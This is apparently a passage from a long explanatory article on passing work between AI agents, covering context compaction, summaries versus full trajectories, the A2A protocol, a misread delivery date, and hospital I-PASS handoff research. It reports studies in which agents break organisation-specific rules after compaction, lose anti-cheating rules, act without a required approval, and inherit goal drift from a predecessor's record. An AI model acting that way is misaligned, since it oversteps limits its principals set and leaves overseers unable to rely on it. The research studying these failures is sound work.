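In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed users' constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The summaries kept 17 per cent of the constraints on average. On one of the datasets, they kept about 90 per cent when the histories were a tenth as long. A short summary can still be safe if it keeps the constraints. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents with shortened context broke their constraints in 87 per cent of runs when that context omitted them, and in none when it included them.

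Summaries also lose some kinds of instruction far more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions that people had given coding agents in 44 real sessions. The next summary omitted descriptions of what to build 6.2 per cent of the time, instructions about how to work 35.9 per cent of the time, and bans on doing or touching something 36.8 per cent of the time. An agent can often recover a lost description of the product by rereading the files it has made, but those files may not show that anything was banned. The certificate condition is such a ban, while the number of packs is part of the product description.

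Good results can hide these losses too. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. The average summary had lost about one rule at the first compaction and about two by the tenth. Lost rules didn't come back, because each summary built on the one before. Yet the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed when compaction happened more often. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the rules.

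Training protects some rules better than others. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on requests that a rule in their context prohibited. No model broke a rule while it was fully visible, but after the context was compacted, they broke the rule in 30 per cent of runs. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms that models often follow without instruction, such as refusing to destroy a live database. Almost all the terms of an order between companies are specific to the deal, so the receiving agent's training does little to protect them.

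### When the full trajectory gets in the way

If summaries lose conditions, the sender could pass on its full trajectory instead. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 58,000 coding runs on a benchmark of 500 real software issues, where tests show whether a fix works. One model began each task and another took over at one of seven preset points. Each of the two pairs came from a single vendor: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger Sol.

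The receiver always got the original task and the files as the sender had edited them. Depending on the method, it also got the full trajectory, a summary written by the sender, a summary it wrote itself after reading the trajectory, or nothing else. Ganz and colleagues measured how much of the quality gap between the weaker and the stronger model each method recovered. Zero means the pair did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100 per cent means it matched the stronger one.

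| Passed on with the task and edited files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Sender's summary | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Receiver's own summary | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Nothing more | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A stronger model did better without the weaker model's trajectory. Sol solved 83.7 per cent of the tasks when it worked alone, 79.7 per cent when it had only Luna's edits, and 67.5 per cent when it continued from Luna's full trajectory. For Claude, starting again with Opus solved more tasks than continuing from Haiku's full trajectory. It also cost less ($0.90 a task against $1.61), because the full trajectory was expensive to process.

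When the stronger model went first, removing its trajectory lowered the success rate by 4.7 percentage points for Haiku and 5.6 for Luna compared with full transfer. The weaker models also needed 1.6 and 2.0 times as many steps after the handoff as they did with the sender's summary, which is consistent with having to rediscover what the stronger model had already found.

The length of a trajectory cannot explain all of the damage to the stronger receivers. Luna's summaries were much shorter than its trajectories, but with the summaries Sol recovered only 40 per cent of the gap, compared with 84 per cent with no account. Something in Luna's account of the problem seems to have held Sol back. The Claude results are less clear, because Opus did about equally well with Haiku's summary and with no account. Telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work only raised its success rate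 from 69.3 to 70.5 per cent.

Ganz and colleagues removed the sender's reasoning and its record of what it had tried but left the principal's requirements untouched, so their results do not show that a sender should pass on as little as possible. Even the receivers that got "nothing more" had the complete task from its original source and could run the code. A receiver in a chain of companies may have neither advantage. If B passed on only its own work product, C would lose the date, the quantity and the certificate condition.

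Two smaller tests suggest that a full record helps more when it contains information the receiver cannot find elsewhere. In one, users revealed their requirements over several messages, and Opus recovered 86 per cent of the gap when it took over Haiku's full conversation. In the other, agents searched the web for obscure facts, and Sol recovered 95.8 per cent of the gap when it continued Luna's search. Both tests used only full transfer, so they don't show whether a summary would have worked as well. In the first test, a late handoff also meant that the stronger model was the first to see the whole task.

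### Taking over from another developer's model

Other studies did pass work between models from different developers. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted coding tasks and gave them to a second model to finish. In the main experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B always started the task, and the receiver was another copy of Qwen, Google's Gemma 4 31B or Mistral's Devstral Small 2. The receiver got the task and the unfinished code, either with nothing else or with one of three records: the full trajectory, a free-form summary, or a note with fixed fields for details such as the latest test result and remaining doubts.

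Here the full trajectory helped every receiver. Compared with the code alone, it raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. It also cut the median number of actions and tool results by more than half. Summaries and structured notes saved work too, but they clearly raised the share of solved tasks only for Devstral.

The models' relative strength may explain why this looks like the opposite of what happened when Opus and Sol took over. Qwen and Gemma solved similar shares of the tasks from the code alone, while Devstral solved fewer. Devstral was therefore much like a weaker model taking over from a stronger one, and it gained the most from having a record. Part of its gain came from leaving finished work alone. When Qwen had solved the task before the interruption, Devstral kept the solution intact 77.0 per cent of the time with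 no record and at least 93 per cent of the time with any of the three records. KC and Budathoki also told every receiver to treat the record as history and check it against the code, whereas Ganz and colleagues passed on full trajectories without comment in their main test.

The wording of a record affected the outcome on individual tasks. On one task, only the structured note led to a working solution, because it identified the fault, the relevant test and what was still uncertain. On another, the structured note left it unclear whether a test had passed, and the receiver failed, while receivers given the free-form summary or the full trajectory succeeded. KC and Budathoki also saw receivers trust the sender's interpretation too much and continue with an unproductive approach.

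A receiving model can defer to earlier answers even when it can see the source. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of nine models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. One model wrote the early turns of a conversation and another wrote only the last. When the questions were about a passage that stayed visible throughout, some models stayed consistent with the previous model's answers instead of returning to the text. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale when GPT-5-nano had answered the earlier questions than when it had answered them itself.

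In a second test, which added formatting and wording instructions at each turn, the effect of changing models ranged from an 8-point drop in the success rate to a 13-point gain, measured in percentage points. The largest gain came when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Good earlier turns can evidently set a pattern that a weaker model follows. But GPT-5-nano also gained about 10 points after either of two larger OpenAI models, so much of the effect occurs without a change of vendor. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit when two agents had to solve a maze together, each seeing about half of it. Having a stronger model write the opening messages before a weaker one replaced it recovered much of the performance that the weaker model lost when working with a partner.

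An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from the record of the agent it replaces. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund, while messages pressed them to cut emissions instead. OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal under this pressure, while newer models kept to it almost perfectly when they ran the fund from the start. When the newer models instead took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps and could see its record, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted as well. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had difficulty returning to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. The profit goal was as visible in the instructions as it had been in the runs without drift, so missing information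 cannot explain the change. However, all these takeovers used a single GPT-4o-mini run, and a second simulation, set in an emergency room, suggested that the effect depends heavily on the task.

Chen's experiment comes closest to showing what happens when one developer's model writes a summary and another's acts on it. Chen tested every combination of three models as summary writer and agent, with 15 runs for each, using rules specific to one organisation. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 per cent of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them in 47 per cent of runs with its own summaries and in 7 per cent with GLM's. Chen concludes that violations follow the writer of the summary and not the agent. This is a little too strong, because the agent also affected the results. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate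 ranged from 33 per cent for Claude to 93 per cent for DeepSeek itself.

Salle and colleagues found another difference between receivers when they had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, write the summaries. When reproducing research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own, while GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. This might be because Haiku and Opus come from the same company, but the researchers didn't test summaries from a small OpenAI model for comparison. None of these experiments separates the effect of a vendor boundary from that of differences in the models' abilities.

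### Sending conditions separately from the account of the work

Choosing between a summary and a full record is easier if the sender separates the principal's requirements from its own account of the work. It can pass on the requirements word for word, because they are short and the receiver may have no other source for them. How much of its own reasoning to add depends on whether the receiver is the stronger or the weaker agent, which the sender cannot judge if it knows nothing about the other company's model. Confidentiality may also prevent it from sending a full trajectory to another company.

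Keeping constraints separate from the summary works well inside a single agent. Wang and colleagues built a tool that extracts users' constraints, stores them separately and attaches them to the summary after compaction. It preserved more than 90 per cent of them, and models complied in 93 to 96 per cent of tests. Chen's version puts the rules back after every compaction, which reduced violations to zero in the main tests while adding about 47 tokens. But in tests by Salle and colleagues, merely storing the full history where the agent could look it up brought no improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with it.

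When agents belong to different companies, the sender controls only its own message. If B gives C the certificate condition in full, C's software may still remove it during compaction a few days later. Chen found that compaction did no damage to a rule in the system message, which holds the standing instructions written by an agent's operator. Many frameworks preserve that message. When the same rule arrived as a user's instruction, violations rose by 50 percentage points after compaction, and when it arrived in a tool's output, they rose by 33 points. An outside agent's message normally arrives by one of these two less protected routes, so whether the condition survives depends on software that the supplier or its vendor controls.

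## Shared message formats and shared meaning

B and C can understand B's order differently even if every word of it reaches C and stays in C's context. For a handoff to work, the message has to arrive, the receiving software has to parse it (split it correctly into fields such as quantity and date), and both agents have to mean the same thing by each field. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, call these the communication, syntactic and semantic layers. Agent standards now cover arrival and parsing fairly well, but most leave shared meaning to the companies involved.

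### One delegation under A2A

A2A covers much of what B and C need to exchange work. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and in August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), lists production uses that cross company boundaries. Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers in the same way.

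The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools rather than to each other, belongs to the same foundation, and one task can use both protocols. For example, C could receive B's order through A2A and then check its stock through MCP. B would not see the stock check, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats agents as opaque. They cooperate using declared abilities and exchanged information, without revealing their plans, memory or tools. This lets competing vendors connect their agents without exposing how they work, but it also hides most of the evidence B could use to judge whether C has understood the order.

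Suppose B places the battery order through A2A. B first fetches C's Agent Card, a file at a standard web address that gives C's name, abilities, network address and login requirements. The card describes each skill with a name, a short description, some tags and perhaps a few examples. Ghumare (2026) points out in the developer's guide *A2A v1.0* that these descriptions have no formal meaning, so deciding whether a skill fits a task still requires a model or hand-written rules. For example, "Sells industrial batteries" may or may not include arranging the transport.

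B then sends a Message made of one or more parts, each of which holds text, a file, a link or structured data. C normally responds by creating a Task, with an identifier that both agents use from then on, and reports changes in the task's state. C returns any output, such as an order confirmation, as an Artifact. The specification defines the fields of all four objects, but none of those fields is for a quantity, a delivery date or a condition. B has to put those inside the message parts, in any arrangement.

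A task is always in one of nine states:

| State | Meaning | Example from the battery order |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The receiver has acknowledged the task | C has the order |
| Working | The receiver is processing it | C is checking its stock |
| Input required | The receiver needs more information | C asks for the factory's address |
| Authorisation required | The receiver needs authentication or approval | C wants proof that B may commit the manufacturer's money |
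| Completed | The task has finished successfully | C returns an order confirmation |
| Failed | The task has ended with an error | C's stock system has crashed |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion | B withdraws the order in time |
| Rejected | The receiver has decided not to do the task | C doesn't sell to the manufacturer's country |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | C's software has set no usable state |

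Completed, failed, cancelled and rejected are final states. The two "required" states only interrupt the task, and C can resume work once it has what it needs.

### What "completed" means to the sender

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the A2A task state "completed" as meaning that a task has finished successfully. The agent that did the work sets this state, and A2A has no step in which the sender inspects the result and accepts or refuses it. B therefore learns that C considers the job done, but not how C understood the job or whether anyone compared the result with the request.

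The word "completed" is ambiguous even when C uses it carefully. C could mark the task as completed when it accepts the order, when the packs leave the warehouse or when they reach the factory, and these events may be weeks apart. If B takes "completed" to mean delivered, it may report to A that the packs have arrived when C has only accepted the order.

Completion also makes a mistake harder to correct. B can't cancel a completed task or send further messages about it. B can open a new task that refers to the old one, but by then C may have booked the lorry. Even while a task is running, C only has to try to cancel it when asked. An agent may also answer a simple request with a direct message and never create a task, which leaves no task state to follow.

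The messages are a poor record because C decides which to keep in the task's history, and B may miss status messages if its connection drops. The A2A specification therefore forbids developers to treat messages as a reliable way to deliver critical information, and it recommends artifacts for results. Suppose C mentions in a status message that the packs will be "ready for collection on 12 March". That phrase would reveal the misunderstanding about the date, but B may never receive it. If C put it in the order confirmation, B could retrieve it later.

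The certificate condition has no dedicated field either. B can send all four parts of it as structured data, but C's software has no standard way to recognise that data as a ban on shipping. C could enforce the ban by keeping the task in the "input required" state until the certificate is on file, but whether it does depends on how C's vendor built it.

### One date, two meanings

Semantic divergence occurs when two agents use the same word or data field with different meanings. For example, B's message to C might contain the field "delivery_date" with the value "2027-03-12". This date format is unambiguous, unlike 12/03, which is 12 March to a British reader and 3 December to an American one. But B uses the field for the day the packs should arrive at the factory, while C treats it as the day to send them. If the journey takes three days, the packs arrive on 15 March, even though every message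 arrived and parsed correctly.

C's interpretation is reasonable. The International Chamber of Commerce's standard trade terms, known as Incoterms, define delivery in several ways. Under "Carriage Paid To", the seller arranges and pays for transport, as C does here, but legally delivers the goods when it hands them to the carrier. Under "Delivered at Place", delivery happens at the named destination. A sales agent whose company mostly uses "Carriage Paid To" has good reason to think that a delivery date is the day the lorry leaves.

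C then passes the mistake on by asking D to collect the pallets on 12 March. D does so and cannot notice anything wrong, because it has followed its instructions exactly.

In conventional software, a programmer would have decided once what the field meant. A mismatch with B would affect every order, and somebody would probably investigate after a few late deliveries. A language model agent may interpret the field anew for each order, so it can get one right and the next wrong. The same flexibility can help if B explains why the date matters. If B tells C that the factory starts production on 13 March, C has a good chance of working out that the packs must be there by then.

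Naming the event that a date refers to would remove most of the doubt. UN/EDIFACT, a United Nations standard that companies have used for decades to exchange orders electronically, has separate codes for requested shipping and delivery dates. A2A can carry such codes as data but does not require them.

### A spacecraft and a hospital

Disagreements about what a number means have caused expensive failures in conventional software. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because two programs used different units for the same data. Ground software from Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft, produced files that gave the impulse of each small thruster firing in pound-force seconds. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used these files to model the spacecraft's path, but their software required newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so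 the navigation software underestimated every firing by that factor. The navigators aimed to pass about 226 kilometres above Mars, but investigators later estimated that the orbiter came within 57 kilometres, too low to survive.

The first report of NASA's Mishap Investigation Board, from November 1999, shows how format errors and errors of meaning differ in practice. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of formatting errors and faulty data on the spacecraft's orientation. Once engineers fixed these problems, the files were usable even though the units were wrong, and the bad numbers went into the navigation model.

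Within about a week, the navigators noticed that the numbers looked odd. They could compare them with independent radio tracking of the spacecraft, but this was a weak check because tracking measured motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters mostly pushed at right angles to that line. As with the mistyped quantity in the battery order, the chance of correcting the error depended on what the receiver could compare the message with.

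The interface specification for the files already required metric units, but the supplied software did not follow it, so a better definition would not have saved the orbiter. Attaching a unit to every value and having a program check it could have prevented the loss.

A sender can also believe that a message arrived when it did not. In October 2020, a Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Spokane, Washington, began using a new health-record system from the vendor Cerner. When the system could not match a doctor's order to a valid destination, it put the order in an "unknown queue" without alerting the doctor. The VA's Office of Inspector General reported in July 2022 that the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for tests, referrals and other care by June 2021. VA reviewers identified 149 adverse events for patients. One patient at risk of suicide never received a follow-up psychiatric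 appointment because the order had gone into the queue. The inspectors also found that Cerner had not told the hospital's users about the queue.

This is evidence of what happens when a sender takes "order placed" to mean "order delivered", though it happened inside one vendor's product, not between two vendors' systems that disagreed about a word. A sender could make a similar mistake with the A2A state "submitted", which confirms that C has acknowledged the task. If C passes part of the work to D, B receives no confirmation that D has it.

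### Early attempts to define meaning formally

Researchers tried to standardise the meaning of agents' messages long before language models. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, dates from the early 1990s. Each KQML message carried a performative, a label for the sender's act, such as asking or telling. It could also name an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defined the terms in the message. A few years later, a standards body called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) kept this structure in its own language, FIPA-ACL, and defined every act in logic.

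The act of informing shows how this worked. Write Bel_C φ for "C believes that φ is true". Leaving aside a clause about uncertainty, C may inform B of φ only if

Bel_C φ ∧ ¬Bel_C(Bel_B φ ∨ Bel_B ¬φ).

In words, C must believe φ and must not think that B already has a view on it. The intended effect is Bel_B φ, meaning that B comes to believe φ too. FIPA-ACL had similar definitions for requesting, agreeing and refusing, and a standard message for a receiver to report that it had not understood.

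Let φ be the statement "delivery is on 12 March". Under the definition, C is stating a fact, not proposing a date, and must not lie. The definition doesn't specify what "delivery" means, so B and C also need an ontology that distinguishes departure from arrival. Someone has to write that ontology, and both companies have to adopt it.

Enforcement was also a problem, because nobody outside C can check what C believes. The computer scientist Munindar Singh raised this objection in 1998 in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles*, observing that agents from different vendors still could not communicate with each other. He proposed defining messages by the commitments they create between the parties, which outsiders can check. His objection is at least as strong for today's agents, because A2A is designed to hide their workings, and a language model has no list of beliefs to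 inspect even if its vendor allows access.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the weak adoption of KQML, FIPA-ACL and related systems largely to their ontologies. People had to write and maintain them by hand, they broke down in open-ended settings, and they fitted poorly with the interfaces web services were adopting. Few companies had agreed on the shared vocabulary that the formal definitions needed in order to be precise.

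### Two assessments of today's protocols

Designers of newer protocols have mostly made the opposite choice, creating standards that are easy to adopt and specify little about meaning. In April 2026, Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols on nine features, three in each of three layers. A protocol received full marks for a feature its specification explicitly supported, and partial marks for indirect or implementation-dependent support. Thirteen of the 18 received full marks for transporting messages, eight for maintaining a shared context, and only a handful for clarifying requests or for verifying that an action matches the intention behind it.

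A2A did better than most, with full marks on eight features, including clarification, and partial marks on verification. Elsewhere in the survey, however, Yuan and colleagues write that neither MCP nor A2A specifies how agents should negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. Both judgements are defensible, because A2A's "input required" state gives C a standard way to ask which event B's date refers to, but C will ask only if it notices that there are two possibilities.

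When a protocol does not fully specify what a message means, developers fill the gap with their own prompts, adapters and other code. Yuan and colleagues regard this as technical debt, a shortcut that creates more work later. A company's partners usually cannot see its fix. Each additional protocol a company supports also requires more translation code, which can itself change the meaning of a message.

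For the survey, Yuan and colleagues assessed documents and ran no agents, and they describe their scores as interpretive. Their description of A2A uses operation names that version 1.0 replaced, and at least one of their criticisms is partly out of date. They object that a sender cannot tell from generic error codes whether an agent refused a task or had a technical fault. In version 1.0, an agent can mark a task it refuses as "rejected" and one that ends in an error as "failed".

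Another assessment of written specifications gave A2A a far lower score. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) examined in June 2026 whether A2A version 1.0.1 and four other protocols support self-governance by groups of agents. They looked for support for membership, deliberation, voting, preserving minority views, referring decisions to a person, and auditing. A2A received one point out of a possible 12, and no protocol received more than two. A2A's point was partial credit for membership, because agents can announce themselves with Agent Cards.

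A purchase order needs no vote or record of minority views, so most of this gap doesn't matter to B and C, but the lack of auditing does. Kang and Diponegoro found that A2A's optional traceability extension adds identifiers that link related records but does not make logs tamper-evident, so later alterations could go unnoticed. They therefore classed auditing as absent.

That slightly understates what the extension offers. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an agent returning a structured log of its steps, including its calls to tools and other agents. If one of those agents also supports the extension, the caller's log can include that agent's log. In the battery order, C's log could include D's, so B could follow the whole delegation. B would still depend on C and D to support the extension and report their steps honestly, and the design gives B no way to detect whether either had edited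 its log afterwards. Kang and Diponegoro also gave MCP partial credit for auditing because it keeps session state and returns structured results. A2A seems to deserve the same credit for its task identifiers, timestamps and artifacts.

They also classed referral to a person as absent, because A2A doesn't define when it must happen. But Ghumare describes how an agent that needs human approval can move its task to "authorisation required", and the agent that delegated the task can pass the request up the chain. C could use this to get a decision about the certificate from someone at the manufacturer, through B and A.

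The two assessments therefore conflict less than their scores suggest. A2A provides ways to ask a question and wait for approval, and an optional format for traces, but it leaves each agent to decide when to use them.

### How much meaning to standardise

A2A gives a shared meaning to its own terms, such as task and artifact, but almost none to the contents of a message. Its supporters describe it in different ways. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) credits the protocol with a "common semantic model". In the same release, the Cisco engineer Luca Muscariello calls A2A a "syntactic layer" and sees an opportunity to build richer semantics. Muscariello's description is closer to the specification.

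Richer standards would save companies from negotiating the same definitions repeatedly. If 20 companies all trade with one another, they form 190 pairs, and each pair might need its own agreement about what a delivery date is. With a shared vocabulary, each company maps its terms only once. A standard would also help with errors that receivers are unlikely to notice on their own. C has no reason to question the date in B's order, because the date makes sense as C interprets it.

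Shared standards also require companies to agree on a vocabulary for every trade, and fixed fields can misrepresent unusual deals. A form with one delivery date cannot describe an order that should arrive in two shipments, so an agent may enter the first date and leave out the second. Standards also have to change. Version 1.0 of A2A changed the message format, which according to Ghumare broke every program that parsed the previous version. The official JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. Format changes tend to cause visible errors, but if a new version redefined "delivery date", an agent still using the old definition would parse every message successfully and misread the date.

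Companies can standardise more meaning without writing a universal ontology. A2A lets anyone define an extension, and an agent can list one as required on its Agent Card. A group of battery suppliers could publish an extension with exact definitions for the fields of an order. If C required it and B did not declare support, C's software would return an error. This makes sure B's developers know about the definitions, although B can declare support and still get a field wrong.

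Extensions can also fragment a standard. A2A does not define how to transmit an agent's tool calls or reasoning. trpc-group's *a2a interaction*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, describes how that framework sends them in fields that A2A leaves open for extra data. An agent built with other software may receive those fields intact but be unable to interpret them.

Agora, another protocol in the survey, lets agents develop their own standards as they work. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, two agents first settle the details of a task in ordinary language, then record the result in a Protocol Document, which specifies the fields, units and permitted values. Later messages refer to the document by its hash, a short string computed from the text that changes if the text does. For frequent tasks, the agents generate ordinary code that follows the document, so they no longer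 need a language model to interpret each message. If a message doesn't fit, they negotiate again.

This would suit B and C if they traded often. It takes less compute than running a model every time, and the meaning of a field can't vary from one order to the next. But a matching hash proves only that both agents have the same text. If the document includes the words "delivery date" without explaining them, the agents can still disagree about what they mean.

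Language models weaken one old objection to formal vocabularies, because they can draft translations between two companies' terms that specialists once had to write by hand. But a translation may be wrong, and if a model writes a new one for every message, each could be wrong in a different way. Yuan and colleagues recommend using fixed, versioned translations that always give the same result, and asking for clarification or referring the matter to a person when a term is ambiguous.

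No experiment has compared these options, but the failures above suggest that formal definitions are most worth the effort for facts that are easy to misread and hard to correct, such as units, currencies, places and the event that a date refers to. Agents can discuss the rest of a task in ordinary language. Payment systems are already moving in this direction. The Agent Payments Protocol works alongside A2A to handle payment authorisation, and the Linux Foundation says more than 60 organisations in payments and finance support it.

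For the battery order, a field called "latest arrival at the buyer's factory" would be easy to add, and C would be unlikely to misunderstand it. A clear field name would not be enough for the certificate, because the executors that Sun and colleagues tested usually went ahead without a required approval unless the handoff also forbade the action. A standard field for conditions would therefore have to include the ban, in a form that C's software can enforce before it books a lorry.

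## What research on hospital handoffs found

A standard field can get the certificate condition to C, but B doesn't learn how C understood it. Doctors and nurses face the same problem when they hand over patients at shift change. Some hospitals train the person taking over to restate the plan, so the person leaving can correct any misunderstanding. Research on hospital handoffs is much older than research on AI agents, although most of it concerns people who work in the same building.

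### Why accountability is part of the definition

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) describes a handoff as a transfer of information and accountability between two health professionals. The Royal College of Nursing, which represents nurses in Britain, cites a definition of a handover (the usual British word) as a transfer of "professional responsibility and accountability" for some or all of a patient's care. That definition doesn't mention information. The college also tells nurses that they are personally accountable for making the handover safe.

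A handoff can fail even when all the information is passed on, if it's unclear who should act on it. Suppose a day doctor tells a night doctor that a blood test is due at ten. If each assumes that the other will read the result, nobody acts on it. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 74 safety reports from orthopaedic surgery at two American trauma centres in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. Communication between staff had broken down in 40 per cent of them. The most common problem was confusion about who was responsible for the patient, ahead of inadequate information. In the same way, B could give C every detail of the certificate condition while each agent assumed that the other would obtain the certificate.

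### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a structure for handoffs that the paediatrician Amy Starmer and her colleagues developed in 2011. Each letter stands for one part.

| Part | In a hospital | In the battery order |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher" who may get worse | The order is on hold until a certificate is on file |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the plan | 400 packs, which the factory needs by 12 March |
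| Action list | Each task, with a time and an owner | The supplier's compliance office files the certificate by 9 March |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What could go wrong and what to do then | If there is no certificate, C keeps the packs in the warehouse and tells the manufacturer |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up, asks questions and restates the main tasks | C tells B what it will do and on which days |

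The sender supplies the first four parts, which have room for a binding condition's owner and fallback. AI agents often omit these two details from their handoffs. The receiver supplies the fifth part, and the sender checks it against what they meant and corrects any differences. Only this part gives the sender evidence of what the receiver understood. It can also settle who is accountable, because the receiver states which tasks they are taking on.

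### Fewer errors at nine hospitals

The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014). The researchers introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. Each hospital counted errors for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then counted errors for another six months, at the same time of year as the first count. Research nurses searched patients' records and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

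Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, or injuries caused by errors, fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one of the six, the rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the combined fall would have been about 17 per cent. The rate rose slightly at two of the other three, by amounts that could be due to chance. Yet handoffs improved at all nine, so better handoffs did not reliably bring fewer errors. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, but medication errors, which made up nearly half the total at the start, did not change significantly.

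Every hospital adopted the programme, so the study had no control group. Another safety campaign or new software might have reduced errors over the same period. The hospitals started in three waves, so a single outside event is less likely to explain all the improvements. Injuries that no one could have prevented stayed at about the same rate, which suggests that the later patients were not easier to treat, but a different safety campaign would also have left those injuries unchanged. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, and the doctors who classified it agreed with each other only moderately. Starmer and colleagues think their programme was the most likely cause but acknowledge that the study's design cannot prove it.

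The study also can't show how much of the improvement came from restating, because the hospitals introduced the I-PASS structure together with a two-hour workshop, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign.

### Better handoffs without better outcomes

Stenquist and colleagues adapted I-PASS for orthopaedic surgery and compared written handoffs from before the change with those from 18 months later. Eight of nine elements appeared significantly more often in the later handoffs. But rates of readmission, blood clots, infection and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients treated before the change and the 972 treated after it.

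This is weaker evidence against I-PASS than it may seem. The comparison had about a fifth as many patients as the nine-hospital study, and readmissions depend on many things besides handoffs. Stenquist and colleagues did not count medical errors, which would have required research nurses to review all the records. They also introduced the new format by email, without the workshops.

A more general weakness of their quality measure is that it records whether an element is present, not whether it is correct. In *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents*, senior trainees observed 38 handoff sessions that already followed the I-PASS format. Doctors passed on incorrect information in 26 per cent of the sessions and left out contingency planning in about a third.

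*Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* (Soares, Rodrigues and Carmona, 2023) describes a meta-analysis that found benefits for patients, staff and organisations, but publication bias and weak methods limited its conclusions. The paper also cites a review of systematic reviews that found no single best tool and no high-quality evidence of what good practice is. Many newer studies measure only the handoff. For example, in *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* (Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), staff at a Sudanese hospital used four of the five I-PASS parts more often after training, and had already been using the fifth, the action list, every time. The study did not measure errors or harm.

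Staff may also stop using a structure they find burdensome. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospital doctors and other clinicians used a written I-PASS tool 45 per cent of the time during a pilot and stopped using it afterwards. Some objected to filling it in for stable patients, and some suspected that the night staff never read it.

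### What survives a chain of handovers

Most of these studies look at one handoff at a time. In a 2005 pilot study, Pothier, Monteiro and colleagues passed details of 12 simulated patients through a chain of five nursing handovers. When the nurses relied on speech alone, they had lost all the information after three handovers. When they took notes, they retained 31 per cent after all five. When a typed sheet accompanied the conversation, they lost very little. In a similar experiment two years later, doctors retained 2.5 per cent of the information with speech alone, 85.5 per cent with notes and 99 per cent with a printed sheet. The large difference between the note-taking results suggests that retention depends heavily on who takes the notes, but the printed sheet worked best in both experiments.

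A written record did less well in a harder test. In *Measurement of Information Transfer During Simulated Sequential Complete Shift-to-Shift Intraoperative Handoffs*, Schiavi, Mershon and colleagues (2023) had anaesthetists hand over a complicated simulated patient during spinal surgery. They ran 32 chains of up to four handoffs. In half of the chains, the person handing over worked from memory, and in the other half they used a structured summary that software had drawn from the patient's record. Everyone then answered 25 questions about the patient without looking anything up, for a maximum score of 50.

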